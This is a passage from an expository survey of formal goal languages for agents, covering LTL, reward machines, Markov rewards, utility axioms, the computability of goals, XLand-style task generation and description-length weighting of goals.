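Subramani and colleagues prove that no reward machine can reproduce the ranking in the second column, where the perfect policy comes first and all the others tie. Discounting gives the distant future almost no weight, so an imperfect policy's expected return approaches the perfect policy's as e shrinks towards 0. If all the imperfect policies had the same return, it would therefore have to equal the perfect policy's return.

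An owner may have reason not to want that ranking. On a real robot, every policy has some chance of slipping, so the formula scores them all at 0 and gives the robot no reason to be careful. The usual remedy, shown in the last column, is to make the requirement cover only a finite period.

LTL is also limited because a formula can only be true or false. In an office without randomness, one policy might always bring coffee, another always tea, and a third nothing. Each policy produces a single history, so a formula can only sort the three into two groups. It can't rank coffee above tea and tea above nothing, but rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can.

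### Seventeen languages compared

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 languages in this way. That makes 289 ordered pairs, counting each language paired with itself, and for every pair they proved either that the first language can express everything the second can or that it can't. Five of the languages that people use or could plausibly use turned out to be mutually incomparable: each can produce policy orderings that none of the other four can. Besides LTL and reward machines, these are:

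- Limit average reward, which scores a policy by its reward per step in the long run.
- Regularised reinforcement learning, which adds to each reward a term that depends on the probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions.
- Outer nonlinear Markov rewards, which apply some function to a policy's expected return and rank policies by the result.

The table gives a goal for each of the five, and some of the languages in which it has no equivalent.

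| Language | A ranking it can produce | Some languages that can't produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machines | Different doors in the two rooms beat the same door in both | Markov rewards, regularised reinforcement learning |
| LTL | Never leaving the path beats any chance of leaving it | Markov rewards, reward machines |
| Limit average reward | Coffee for ever beats tea for ever, which beats nothing | LTL |
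| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | A chance of success of at least one half is good enough, and a higher chance is no better | LTL, reward machines, limit average reward |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Choosing at random beats either fixed choice | LTL, reward machines, limit average reward |

Each language also has weaknesses. Limit average reward, for example, is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite period. Two routes that end at the same charger, where the robot then stays forever, have the same average reward even if only one of them passes the coffee machine.

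Arbitrary functions from histories to numbers are strictly more expressive than LTL, reward machines and limit average reward, because they can reproduce every ordering of policies that those languages can produce, and others besides. But they can't express the goal of getting coffee with probability "at least one half". If a function gives a history with coffee a higher number than one without, then raising the probability of coffee always raises the expected number, even above one half. Functions that score the whole probability distribution over histories can express this goal as well as all the earlier orderings. The most expressive "language" simply lists the ranking of all policies. It can express everything by definition, but it has little practical use.

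Subramani and colleagues conclude that no language is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise, though they didn't study tractability. Someone with a particular task benefits more from knowing which distinctions each language cannot express than from looking for the most expressive one.

Some of Subramani and colleagues' results depend on technicalities. For example, they prove that an ordinary discounted return is as expressive as any function from histories to numbers if we can apply an arbitrary function to the return before averaging. The proof stores the history in the digits of the return. With ten possible transitions, rewards from 0 to 9 and a discount factor slightly below one tenth, no two histories have the same return, so the function can recover the history and assign any number to it. An ordinary computer stores about sixteen decimal digits, so it could record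 only about the first sixteen steps this way. Other results use a separate reward function for every possible transition. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with limits on precision and on the number of reward functions.

The comparison also covers only stationary policies, which choose actions based on the current state alone. Its negative results hold without this restriction, since a counterexample among stationary policies is still a counterexample, but some of its positive results don't. In a single room with two doors that both lead back into it, one policy could toss a coin at the start and use the same door ever after, while another tosses a coin at every step. On average, both use each door half the time, so any language that depends only on how often each transition happens ranks them equally. A reward machine that rewards using the same door twice in a row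 gives the first policy a reward at every step after the first, and the second policy a reward half as often on average. The comparison leaves out the first policy because it has to remember its coin toss and so isn't stationary.

### LTL against reward machines

A proof shows that neither LTL nor reward machines can express everything the other can, yet researchers sometimes call LTL more expressive. This apparent disagreement is mostly about whether to compare the sets of histories each language can pick out or the policy orderings it can produce.

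LTL can pick out the histories in which the robot keeps returning to the door forever. A reward machine can't do this by giving those histories a return above some cutoff. Take a history that falls short of the cutoff because the robot eventually stops returning. If we change the history so that the robot does keep returning, but make the change late enough, discounting keeps the return below the cutoff even though the altered history meets the condition. In this sense LTL can express something that reward machines can't, whatever the policies are. Reward machines have an advantage over LTL in ordering policies, as the example of coffee, tea and nothing shows.

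Even for sets of histories, though, LTL is not strictly more expressive than reward machines. LTL can't require the robot to be at its charger at every even step while letting it be anywhere at odd steps. A formula can count steps only by using "next", because "until" doesn't specify how many steps pass. If a formula contains "next" n times, it has the same truth value for every history in which the robot is away from the charger at exactly one step and that step comes after step n. But the goal is met only if that step is odd. A reward machine can express this goal with only two states. It switches between them at every step and gives a reward of −1 whenever the robot is away from the charger at an even step, so the return is 0 exactly when the robot meets the goal.

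LTL can express the even-step condition if the environment's state includes a clock that shows whether the step is even. The formula is then *always (if the step is even, the robot is at the charger)*. If every run ends after the same number of steps, a reward machine can follow the automaton for any LTLf formula and give a reward of 1 at the end if the formula is true. LTL mainly adds the ability to state conditions on the infinite future.

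### Penalties and strict priorities

Suppose the robot has two plans. Plan A delivers the coffee with probability 0.80 and never breaks the vase. Plan B delivers it with probability 0.99 but breaks the vase with probability 0.03. Three ways of writing the goal lead to different scores:

| Goal | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for a delivery, −5 for a broken vase, no discounting | 0.80 | 0.99 − 5 × 0.03 = 0.84 | B |
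| Probability of *eventually delivered and always not broken* | 0.80 | at least 0.96 | B |
| Lowest risk to the vase first, then the most deliveries | no risk | risk of 0.03 | A |

Plan B is better by a wide margin under the formula, where a broken vase is a failure no worse than missing coffee. It is only narrowly better under the rewards, and a penalty above about 6.3 would reverse the choice. The third goal is a strict priority, also called a lexicographic order because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

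A large penalty can imitate a strict priority unless the risk is too small. For any fixed penalty, the robot would accept a small enough risk in exchange for more coffee. If plan B's risk were 0.0003 instead of 0.03, the penalty would have to exceed 633 before the robot chose plan A.

Subramani and colleagues prove the stronger result that some strict priorities have no numerical representation, even if we may assign a number to each policy in any way we like. Their argument transfers easily to the vase. Suppose the robot first chooses whether to knock the vase over, and then whether to deliver the coffee. It can take each action with any probability, so every combination of breakage risk and delivery probability is possible.

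Suppose that some function gives every policy a number, with higher numbers for policies that the vase-first rule ranks higher. At each level of risk, the policy that always delivers must have a higher number than the one that never does, so there is a fraction between the two numbers. The ranges between these pairs of numbers can't overlap for different levels of risk, because every policy with a lower risk ranks above every policy with a higher one. Each level of risk therefore has a fraction of its own. But we can arrange all the fractions in a single endless list, and we can't do this with the levels of risk, which include all the real numbers between 0 and 1. Therefore, no such function exists.

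The proof needs a continuum of risks. If every possible risk were a multiple of one in a thousand, a penalty above 1,000 would be enough, since a delivery is worth at most 1. A penalty that works for one set of plans may fail when the robot discovers another, and this matters more to a designer than whether there are enough numbers to rank every plan.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

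Strict priority is one way to combine several objectives. According to Subramani and colleagues, Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards can't express some multi-objective tasks, some risk-sensitive tasks, and some "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do.

In another multi-objective task, the robot serves coffee to one of two colleagues at each step, and the owner wants the less well served colleague to get as much as possible. Always serving the same person leaves the other with nothing, while choosing at random each time gives each about half the coffee. A Markov reward can't make the random policy better than both fixed ones, because the random policy's expected return lies between theirs.

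A risk-sensitive owner cares about the spread of results as well as the average. Suppose the owner values coffee at the square root of the number of cups. One cup for certain is worth 1, while an even chance of three cups or none is worth only about 0.87, so the owner prefers the certain cup. A robot that gets a fixed reward for each cup will take the gamble, because it brings 1.5 cups on average. Rewards of 1 for the first cup, 0.41 for the second and 0.32 for the third would give the right preference, but the reward then depends on how many cups have already arrived. A reward machine can keep track of that count up to a fixed number.

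"Always be able to get back to the charger" is a modal goal because it depends on what the robot could do. Two robots in different offices could have identical histories, even if one was always able to return and the other went through a door that locked behind it. A language based only on the history cannot distinguish these two cases. A designer who knows the building can penalise the robot for going through that door, but the penalty would make no sense in an office where the door doesn't lock.

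### When a sum of rewards is enough

Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards, now looks false as stated. Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions under which it holds, allowing the discount factor to vary between transitions.

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough. They guarantee a utility function over histories, and we can define each step's reward as the resulting change in utility. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the agent, or whoever gives the reward, may have to remember everything that has happened.

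For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t). This factor lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on t, but not on the two histories. A preference order satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function of the form

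u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where h is the rest of the history and the empty history has utility 0. If γ(t) is always 1, for example, an agent that faces an even chance of two histories doesn't mind which of them comes after a delay. A factor of 0 has the effect of ending the run, because nothing afterwards counts.

The task "coffee first, then mail" shows how a goal can fail the fifth axiom. Let t be a visit to the coffee machine, and compare a history in which the robot goes on to the mail room with one in which it goes home. Without t in front, neither history completes the task, so the owner is indifferent between them. With t in front, the first history completes the task, so the owner prefers it. No γ(t) satisfies the axiom, because multiplying a difference of zero can't produce a positive one. If the robot's observations record whether it has been to the coffee machine, the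 histories that follow t differ from those without it, and this violation doesn't arise.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) reaches a similar result from an axiom that is easier to judge by intuition. The axiom, memorylessness, requires that an agent's preferences between continuations depend only on its current state, not on the path that led there.

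The proof follows directly from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. We can rank lotteries over the possible futures h after a transition t either by themselves or with t in front of each future. Memorylessness guarantees that both rankings are the same, and by the theorem, two utility functions for the same ranking differ only by a positive scaling and a shift. The utility of "t, then h" must therefore be r(t) + m(t) × u(h), where the shift r(t) acts as a reward and the multiplier m(t) is positive.

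This multiplier can exceed 1, unlike the discount in Bowling and colleagues' theorem. For example, after a robot picks up a larger tray, every delivery might count double. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to recover a plain sum of rewards. An even stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, makes utility depend only on the starting and final states. Utility is then the difference between two numbers, one for each state, which suits goals that any of several end states would satisfy.

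Neither theorem supports the hypothesis for the standard case of a Markov reward with one constant discount factor. Subramani and colleagues point out that the axiomatic results need a discount factor that can vary between transitions, while their comparison keeps it constant. Some of the failures they found could therefore be due to the constant discount factor. They leave the comparison with variable discounts to future work.

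### Are goals that break the axioms reasonable?

An owner can reasonably want coffee before mail, or a robot that always passes people on the same side. These goals violate memorylessness only because the state leaves out something the owner cares about. Adding memory to the state solves the problem, but it gives the agent more states to learn about.

Violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are harder to defend. Suppose an environment allows only finitely many histories, and we judge policies only by the lotteries over histories they produce. Subramani and colleagues show that any ordering that no function from histories to numbers can represent must then violate continuity or independence. If rationality requires both axioms, a more expressive language may offer little benefit.

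The "at least one half" goal violates independence because its owner prefers certain coffee to no coffee, but is indifferent between certain coffee and an even chance of it. Taken literally, this is odd, since the owner wouldn't give up anything to keep the chance of coffee from falling from certainty to one half. People who set such thresholds usually have some downside in mind that they haven't written down, such as the effort of making the robot more reliable. A goal that included the downside might satisfy independence.

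Fairness is a better case against independence. If two colleagues want the last cup, the owner may think it fairer for the robot to toss a coin than to choose either of them. The owner then prefers the lottery to both of its possible results, which independence rules out. A defender of the axiom can reply that "Ann got the cup after a fair toss" and "the robot gave Ann the cup without a toss" are different outcomes. That seems right, so the designer should record the toss in the state. But if we may redescribe outcomes whenever a preference breaks an axiom, the axioms no longer rule out any preferences. The reply is convincing only when the owner can explain why the difference matters without appealing to the axiom.

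Strict priorities violate continuity, and they can have absurd results. If every movement carries even a one-in-a-billion risk to the vase and standing still carries none, the vase-first robot never moves. Few owners would accept this, which suggests that most people who say safety comes first mean something weaker, such as a limit on acceptable risk or a very large penalty. A strict priority makes more sense when the agent can fully satisfy the first requirement in several ways and uses the second only to choose among them.

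Completeness raises a different objection. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being indifferent between an apple and a banana from having no preference at all, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether we can compare justice with mercy. Someone who is indifferent between two options will prefer either one as soon as it gets slightly better, but someone who can't compare a just verdict with a merciful one will probably still be unable to after one of them improves slightly. Mathematicians have studied utility theory without completeness since the 1960s, but a single reward function can't represent options that can't be compared, because it gives each one a number. An agent that maximises reward will trade one option against the other at the rate those numbers imply, even if the designer never meant to set a rate.

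## Can all possible goals be listed?

If an agent can compare any two outcomes, we can count its possible goals by counting the ways to rank the outcomes. Suppose the office robot can deliver the coffee, break the vase or do nothing. All three outcomes may tie, which gives one ranking. Two may tie above or below the third, which gives six. There are six more without ties, for a total of 13. Four outcomes have 75 rankings, five have 541 and ten have more than 100 million. If we also allow pairs that the agent can't compare, the count rises from 13 to 29 for three outcomes and from 75 to 355 for four.

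When goals also rank lotteries, even three outcomes allow infinitely many goals. The robot's owner gave the idle robot a value of 0.75, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Changing this value to any other number between 0 and 1 would change the ranking of some lotteries, which would make it a different goal. Rounding to two decimal places makes the number of possible goals finite again, but it treats an owner with a value of 0.751 like one with a value of 0.754.

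The number of possible goals grows much faster when goals apply to histories. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and receives one of two observations after each. Each step can go in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 histories of three steps. Under a pass-or-fail goal, each history either passes or fails, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible goals, or about 18 billion billion.

Few of these goals have short descriptions. There are fewer than 2⁴¹ strings of at most 40 bits, which is about five characters of ordinary text. Each string can describe at most one goal, so these strings cover fewer than one goal in eight million. A language can be chosen to give short descriptions to the goals people want, but other goals will then have longer ones. Most of the 2⁶⁴ goals look like the results of 64 coin tosses, and a table of all 64 verdicts is about the shortest way to state one.

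Such tables soon become too large. With 20 steps, there are about a trillion histories, and the table takes up 137 gigabytes. With 100 steps, it has more entries than the Earth has atoms.

### Infinitely many outcomes

If there is no limit on the length of a history, there are infinitely many outcomes, which we can number 0, 1, 2 and so on. In that case no list, even an endless one, contains every goal. Given any list of pass-or-fail goals g₀, g₁, g₂, …, we can define a new goal that accepts outcome n exactly when gₙ rejects it. The new goal differs from g₀ on outcome 0, from g₁ on outcome 1, and so on, so it isn't on the list. The set of goals is therefore "uncountable", which means that every list leaves out some of its members.

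The expressions of a formal language, by contrast, are countable. We can list them by length, and alphabetically within each length. Every goal language therefore omits almost all goals. If we chose a goal by tossing a coin for each outcome, the probability that it could be written in a given language would be zero.

When the researcher Stuart Armstrong posted a draft paper defending the orthogonality thesis, one reader argued in the discussion that if a goal is a ranking of world states, a language with countably many expressions can describe only a vanishingly small minority of goals. The reader concluded that the thesis should make the weaker claim that if an agent with some goal is possible, so is a much more intelligent agent with the same goal.

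Goals that no finite text can state, though, probably make no difference to agents that someone could build. If an agent compares only finitely many outcomes in its lifetime, some finite table agrees with its goal about all of them, and the agent would make the same choices using the table. Engineers also build agents from finite plans. If the plan determines what the agent wants, then the plan and a rule for deriving the goal from it together form a finite description of the goal.

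If a machine stored its goal in a continuous quantity, such as the stiffness of a spring, only the first few of that quantity's infinitely many decimal places could reliably affect what the machine does, because heat and wear disturb the rest.

For agents that someone could build, the length of a goal's description is a more serious limit than uncountability. The table for 100 steps is finite, but too large for anyone to store. Armstrong's draft already excluded such cases, giving the example of a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe.

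### A computable goal missing from every list

A finite text can also state a goal that no program can evaluate. Suppose we number all computer programs and want the robot to print the number of a program that runs forever. This goal defines exactly which outcomes are good, but no algorithm can decide for every number whether its program runs forever. The robot can still pursue the goal by printing the number of a program that obviously does.

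Suppose we keep only the computable goals, those that a total program can evaluate. Such a program takes the number of any outcome, always halts, and returns a whole number or fraction as the outcome's utility. The computable goals are countable, because each has at least one program and programs are finite texts. But no algorithm can list only total programs and include at least one for every computable goal.

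To prove this, suppose that an algorithm prints a list of total programs u₁, u₂, u₃, … We can use the list to build a new goal, d. For each n, it looks at how uₙ ranks outcomes 2n and 2n + 1, and ranks them differently:

- If uₙ ranks outcome 2n above outcome 2n + 1, then d(2n) = 0 and d(2n + 1) = 1.
- Otherwise, d(2n) = 1 and d(2n + 1) = 0.

Outcomes 0 and 1 are left over, and we can give both of them 0. If the list began with the three goals below, the new goal would start like this:

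| Goal on the list | Outcomes compared | Its ranking | Ranking under d |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁: higher numbers are better | 2 and 3 | 3 above 2 | 2 above 3 |
| u₂: all outcomes are equally good | 4 and 5 | tie | 4 above 5 |
| u₃: lower numbers are better | 6 and 7 | 6 above 7 | 7 above 6 |

The new goal, d, is computable. To find the utility of outcome 7, for example, a program runs the listing algorithm until it prints u₃, runs u₃ on outcomes 6 and 7, and reverses the result. Each step finishes in finite time because every program on the list is total. But d can't be on the list, since it differs from each entry on at least one pair of outcomes. Adding d to the list doesn't help, because the same construction then gives another missing goal.

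The proof uses pairs of outcomes because different utilities can represent the same goal. If d only gave outcome n a different number from uₙ, it might still rank all outcomes as uₙ does, for example by adding 1 to every utility. For each entry in the list, d reverses the preference within a pair of outcomes, or breaks the tie if there is one, so its preference ordering differs from every entry's.

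### Questions about programs that no algorithm can answer

The computable goals do form a list in the mathematical sense, because we can list all programs by length and imagine crossing out every program that fails to halt on some outcome. But no algorithm can decide which programs to cross out. If an algorithm could determine whether any given program halts on every outcome, we could apply it to each program in turn and print the ones that pass, which would produce the list that the previous proof rules out.

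Running a program doesn't settle whether it halts on every outcome either. However many outcomes it halts on, there is always another to try, and a program that has been running for a year on one outcome may still halt later or may never halt. For many individual programs, though, the answer is easy to prove. The earlier program that scored the robot's deliveries always halts, because it reads each step of a finite history once and then stops.

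There is also no general way to determine whether two programs express the same goal, even if both are known to halt. Take any program P that needs no input, and let a goal give outcome m a utility of 1 if P halts within m steps, and 0 otherwise. The program that computes this utility always halts, because it runs P for only m steps. If P never halts, every outcome has utility 0, so the goal is the same as complete indifference. If P does halt, later outcomes have a higher utility than outcome 0. An algorithm that could determine whether any such goal is the same as complete indifference could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

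Whether two goals are the same can depend on an unsolved question in mathematics. For example, a short program could give outcome m a utility of 1 if some even number from 4 to m is not the sum of two primes, and 0 otherwise. Its goal is the same as complete indifference only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is still unproven, is true.

If two goal programs rank outcomes differently, comparing them on one pair of outcomes after another will eventually reveal the difference, but if their rankings are the same, the search never ends. Rice's theorem shows that similar limits apply to almost every question about what a program computes. For example, no algorithm can determine for every goal program whether it ever ranks a broken vase above an intact one. A designer who wants a guarantee of this kind has to restrict which programs count as goals.

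### Ways to get a list

One restriction is a time limit: we could let each program run for at most a million computation steps per step of the history, and return 0 if it hasn't finished by then. Every program then halts, and we can list them all. The list omits some goals that take longer to evaluate, including the goal d that we would construct from it. This is a small loss for most purposes, since an agent that needs to evaluate its goal before acting can't use one that takes too long. But an agent could pursue a slower goal by estimating it.

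Another option is a programming language whose grammar makes endless loops impossible. In LOOP, a language from 1967, a program must fix the number of repetitions before it enters a loop. All LOOP programs halt, and a compiler can check that a text is a LOOP program without running it. The standard example of a computable function that LOOP can't express is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than anything a LOOP program can compute. Its absence matters little for utility functions, because if outcomes with higher numbers get higher Ackermann values, "higher numbers are better" gives the same ranking. But LOOP also can't express some computable rankings, because we can construct d from a list of LOOP programs.

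A larger list contains every program that can be proved to always halt from a fixed set of axioms, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. An algorithm can produce this list by going through all the proofs from those axioms and printing a program whenever it finds a proof that the program always halts. The list probably includes nearly every goal program that anyone would write in practice. It leaves out programs that always halt but can't be proved to do so from the axioms. The goal d constructed from this list is again an example. As long as the axioms prove only true statements about halting, d always halts, but the axioms can't prove that it does, because d would then be on the list.

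Another advantage of languages based on finite automata is that an algorithm can compare their goals. To check whether two LTL formulas A and B are true of the same histories, a program combines them into the formula *(A and not B) or (B and not A)*, which is true when exactly one of them is true. It translates this formula into an automaton and searches for a path from the starting state to a loop that meets the automaton's acceptance condition. If it finds one, following the path and repeating the loop forever gives a history of which only one of A and B is true. If it finds none, A and B express the same goal.

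We can therefore list the goals of LTL without repeats by taking the formulas in order of length and dropping any that is equivalent to an earlier one. The list leaves out goals that need unlimited counting, because LTL can only express goals that need finite memory. Checking equivalence can also be slow, since in the worst case the size of the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

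The last option is to list every program, including those that never answer. This list contains all the computable goals, but nobody can remove all the other programs from it. If we run the programs in turns, an endless computation doesn't hold up the rest, and every answer that exists eventually appears. But if a program hasn't answered yet, we may never learn whether it is slow or will never answer. Attempts to weight all computable goals by length therefore give some of the weight to programs that don't state a complete goal.

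For someone choosing a goal for a real robot, a list with a generous time limit is more practical than a list of all programs. The time limit excludes few goals that the robot could use, whereas someone using the list of all programs has no general way to check an entry before relying on it.

### Different rewards for the same goal

A list of reward functions also contains each goal many times. As with utilities, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies compare. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't either, as long as all runs go on forever. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an extra reward of 1 per step adds 10 to the value of every policy.

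If runs can end at different times, adding a constant to every step's reward can change the goal. Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering the coffee and the delivery ends the run. A delivery on the fourth step is worth 0.73 and staying idle is worth 0, so the robot should deliver. If we add 1 to the reward for every step, the delivery is worth about 4.17 and staying idle forever is worth 10, so the robot should stay idle.

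Adding γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to each reward, as a programmer might do to guide the robot early in its training, gives many more duplicates. Suppose that Φ is 0.5 while the robot is carrying coffee and 0 otherwise. For the successful four-step delivery, the rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the coffee | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| Carry it one square | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 |
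| Carry it another square | 0 | −0.05 |
| Deliver it | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Discounted total | 0.729 | 0.729 |

The rewards differ at every step, but the totals are the same because Φ is 0 at the start and at the end. In an endless task with a hundred states, the programmer could freely choose a value of Φ for each state.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that, apart from positive scaling and shifts, this is the only kind of change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. Any other change can make a worse policy look best in some environment. More changes may be harmless in a particular environment. If the office has no vase, for example, the penalty for breaking one can be any number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward function that preserve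 the optimal policies.

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently. Suppose a careful robot always delivers the coffee safely, while a careless one always delivers it but breaks the vase 30% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a delivery and no discounting, the careful robot is best whether the penalty for a broken vase is 1 or 5. But the careless robot scores 0.7 with the smaller penalty, which is better than an idle robot's 0, and −0.5 with the larger one, which is worse. The two penalties therefore define the same goal if we compare only optimal policies, but different goals if we compare whole policy orderings, as Subramani and colleagues do.

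Removing duplicates in this second sense can make an infinite list very short. In the office with two rooms and two doors in each, four policies always use the same door in a given room. Let *a* be the extra reward for using the left door instead of the right in room 1, and *b* the extra reward for doing so in room 2. On a scale where "right, right" scores 0, the other policies score *a*, *b* and *a + b*. Their ranking depends only on whether *a* and *b* are positive, negative or zero, which of them is larger, if either, and whether their sum is positive, negative or zero. This gives 17 possible rankings.

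Four policies can be ranked in 75 ways, so Markov rewards can produce fewer than a quarter of the rankings. A reward machine can produce all 75. It only has to store which door the robot chose first, because after the second step it can then give any reward for the combination of choices in the two rooms.

### Lists of goals for training agents

Researchers who want to train one agent to pursue many goals have to generate those goals automatically. A well-known early example is XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world from the AI company DeepMind, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Its goals are built from about 200 basic statements, such as "I am holding a purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the blue floor". Each goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a set of statements that must all be true. At every time step, a player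 gets a reward of 1 if at least one option is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Because the reward depends only on the current state, these goals, like Markov rewards, have difficulty expressing the order of events.

With three options of three statements each, there are 200⁹ ways to write a goal, or about 5 × 10²⁰. Many of them are equivalent. The order of the options makes no difference, and "see a purple sphere or don't see one" is always satisfied, as is "hold a yellow cube or don't hold one". *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* gives the number of different goals as more than 10¹⁸, and the number of games for two players, each with their own goal, as more than 10³⁷. These figures look slightly too high, because for exactly 200 statements the paper's own bounds put the number of goals between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.3 × 10¹⁸, and the number of games at no more than about 5 ×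 10³⁶. Either way, there are on average more than 200 ways to write each goal.

XLand's goals are simple enough that a program can always determine whether two of them are equivalent. Two goals together contain at most 18 different statements, so the program has to try at most about 262,000 combinations of true and false. If the physics of the world makes some combinations impossible, even more goals are equivalent.

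The same approach also gives a distance between two goals, which is the share of possible combinations in which only one of them gives a reward. For example, "hold the sphere" and "hold the sphere near the pyramid" differ only when a player is holding the sphere away from the pyramid. If holding the sphere and being near the pyramid are independent, this is one of four combinations, so the distance is 0.25. Two goals at a distance of 0 are the same. The measure gives every combination equal weight, even those that rarely occur in play.

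According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last round of training played about 700,000 different games, less than one in 10²⁸ of the possible two-player games. Yet the agents could score some reward in every automatically generated test task, except for a few that were impossible even for people. So an agent can learn to pursue goals it never met in training, at least when those goals combine the same statements as the training goals.

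A later version, XLand 2.0, adds rules that change objects. For example, a new object might replace a sphere and a cube when they come close together. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) puts the number of possible tasks above 10⁴⁰. Most tasks picked at random are probably too hard or too easy to learn from, so the researchers filtered them. In one filter, they ran the agent and a policy that did nothing, and used the task only if the two scores met certain conditions.

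The open-source successor *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) moves these ideas to a flat grid, which makes simulation much faster. *XLand-100B* (2024) lists four ready-made collections, each with a million different tasks. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses XLand-MiniGrid to train an agent that isn't told the goal or the rules and has to work them out from what happens when it acts.

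For agents based on language models, developers have moved from fixed grammars to goals written as programs. In *Agent World Model* (2026), an automated process starts from 100 scenario names and writes the code for 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. In *Agent-World* (2026), a language model writes a task, a program that solves it, and another program that checks an agent's answer. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system for coding tasks in which one agent builds the environment, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem in English. The tests are the formal goal, and they may include a requirement that is missing from the English instructions given to the agent in training.

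This way of generating goals covers far more tasks than XLand's statements about spheres and cubes, but many of the generated tasks are faulty. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that in web environments written by language models, only 48.6% of tasks could be completed within the step limit before any repair. Three rounds of automatic repair raised this to 90.7%.

Developers also remove tasks by trying them out. *Agent-World* keeps a task only if an agent solves it at least twice. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training method that builds on *Agent World Model*, applies two filters that leave about 2,000 tasks. Training on these raised a language model's scores on two tests of tool use, from 35% to 43% and from 74% to 84%, so even a short list can be useful. But if no agent solves a task, such a filter doesn't show whether the task is impossible or only too hard for the agents that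 tried it. It therefore favours goals that existing agents can achieve.

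## Description length and the weighting of goals

A list of possible goals doesn't show which ones an agent is likely to have. The list of LTL goals, for example, contains "deliver the coffee" and "deliver the coffee, then visit the mail room exactly nine times" once each. To predict an agent's goal, or to call one goal more natural than another, we have to give each goal a weight.

The goals on an endless list cannot have equal weights that add up to 1. If each weight were one in a billion, the first two billion goals would add up to 2, and if each were zero, the total would be zero. Some goals must therefore get more weight than others, and the usual proposal is to favour those with short descriptions.

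### From length to weight

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. For a goal, x can be a table with a verdict for each possible history. The table for 20-step histories is enormous, but if the goal is to deliver the coffee, a program of a few lines can print it. A goal with infinitely many outcomes has no finite table, but we can instead use the length of the shortest program that ranks the outcomes correctly.

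In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned lengths into weights by imagining a computer that reads its program from a series of coin tosses. A particular program of n bits then comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the weight of x is the probability that the computer prints x:

m(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print x

Each goal has infinitely many programs, since a programmer can always add a useless line, but the longer versions add little to the goal's weight. If only the shortest program counted, a goal with a description 10 bits shorter than another's would get 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the total weight m(x) always lies between two fixed multiples of 2^(−K(x)), the weight from the shortest program alone, so researchers often treat the two as the same.

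The computer also has to detect where its program ends, so no program may be the beginning of another. As *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains, this rule keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. They add up to less than 1 because some programs never finish. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a similar shortfall as acceptable or correctable. No algorithm can determine in general which programs will finish, so none can compute K(x) for every x.

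It is less clear why a short description should make a goal more likely. The usual defence of simplicity concerns beliefs. If the world's patterns tend to be simple, a learner that prefers simple patterns will often find the true ones. But Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that there are no true goals for a learner to find unless there are moral truths. Without such truths, a preference for simple goals needs some other basis, such as evidence about how agents acquire their goals.

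Carlsmith also suspects that the general principle is less informative than it seems. If the weights add up to 1, at most a thousand goals can have a weight of one in a thousand or more. So under any weighting, every goal beyond some length must have a smaller weight than that. Almost everything of interest depends on which goals are short in the chosen language.

### How much the choice of language matters

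The invariance theorem limits the effect of this choice. For any two universal languages U and V, meaning languages in which a programmer can write any program at all, there is a constant c such that for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To see why, take a program in U that can run any program written in V. If this interpreter is 1,000 bits long, we can turn any V program into a U program by putting the interpreter in front of it, so no description has to grow by more than 1,000 bits. An interpreter for U written in V gives a similar limit in the other direction, and c is the larger of the two.

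The relative weight of two goals depends on the difference between their description lengths, so a change of a thousand bits can matter even in a description of ten million bits. Suppose that goal A takes 2,000 bits in U and goal B takes 2,050. A then has 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times the weight of B. If c is 1,000, the theorem still allows A to take 2,100 bits in V and B only 1,900, which would give B 2²⁰⁰ times the weight of A.

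*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) compares two languages for describing strings of digits. A string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones in a "natural" language, but more complex in a "gruesome" one. A run of zeros is therefore a reason to expect another zero only if there is a reason to prefer the natural language. Similarly, a gruesome goal language could have a one-symbol command for "protect the vase until Friday, then smash it" but need a long formula for "always protect the vase".

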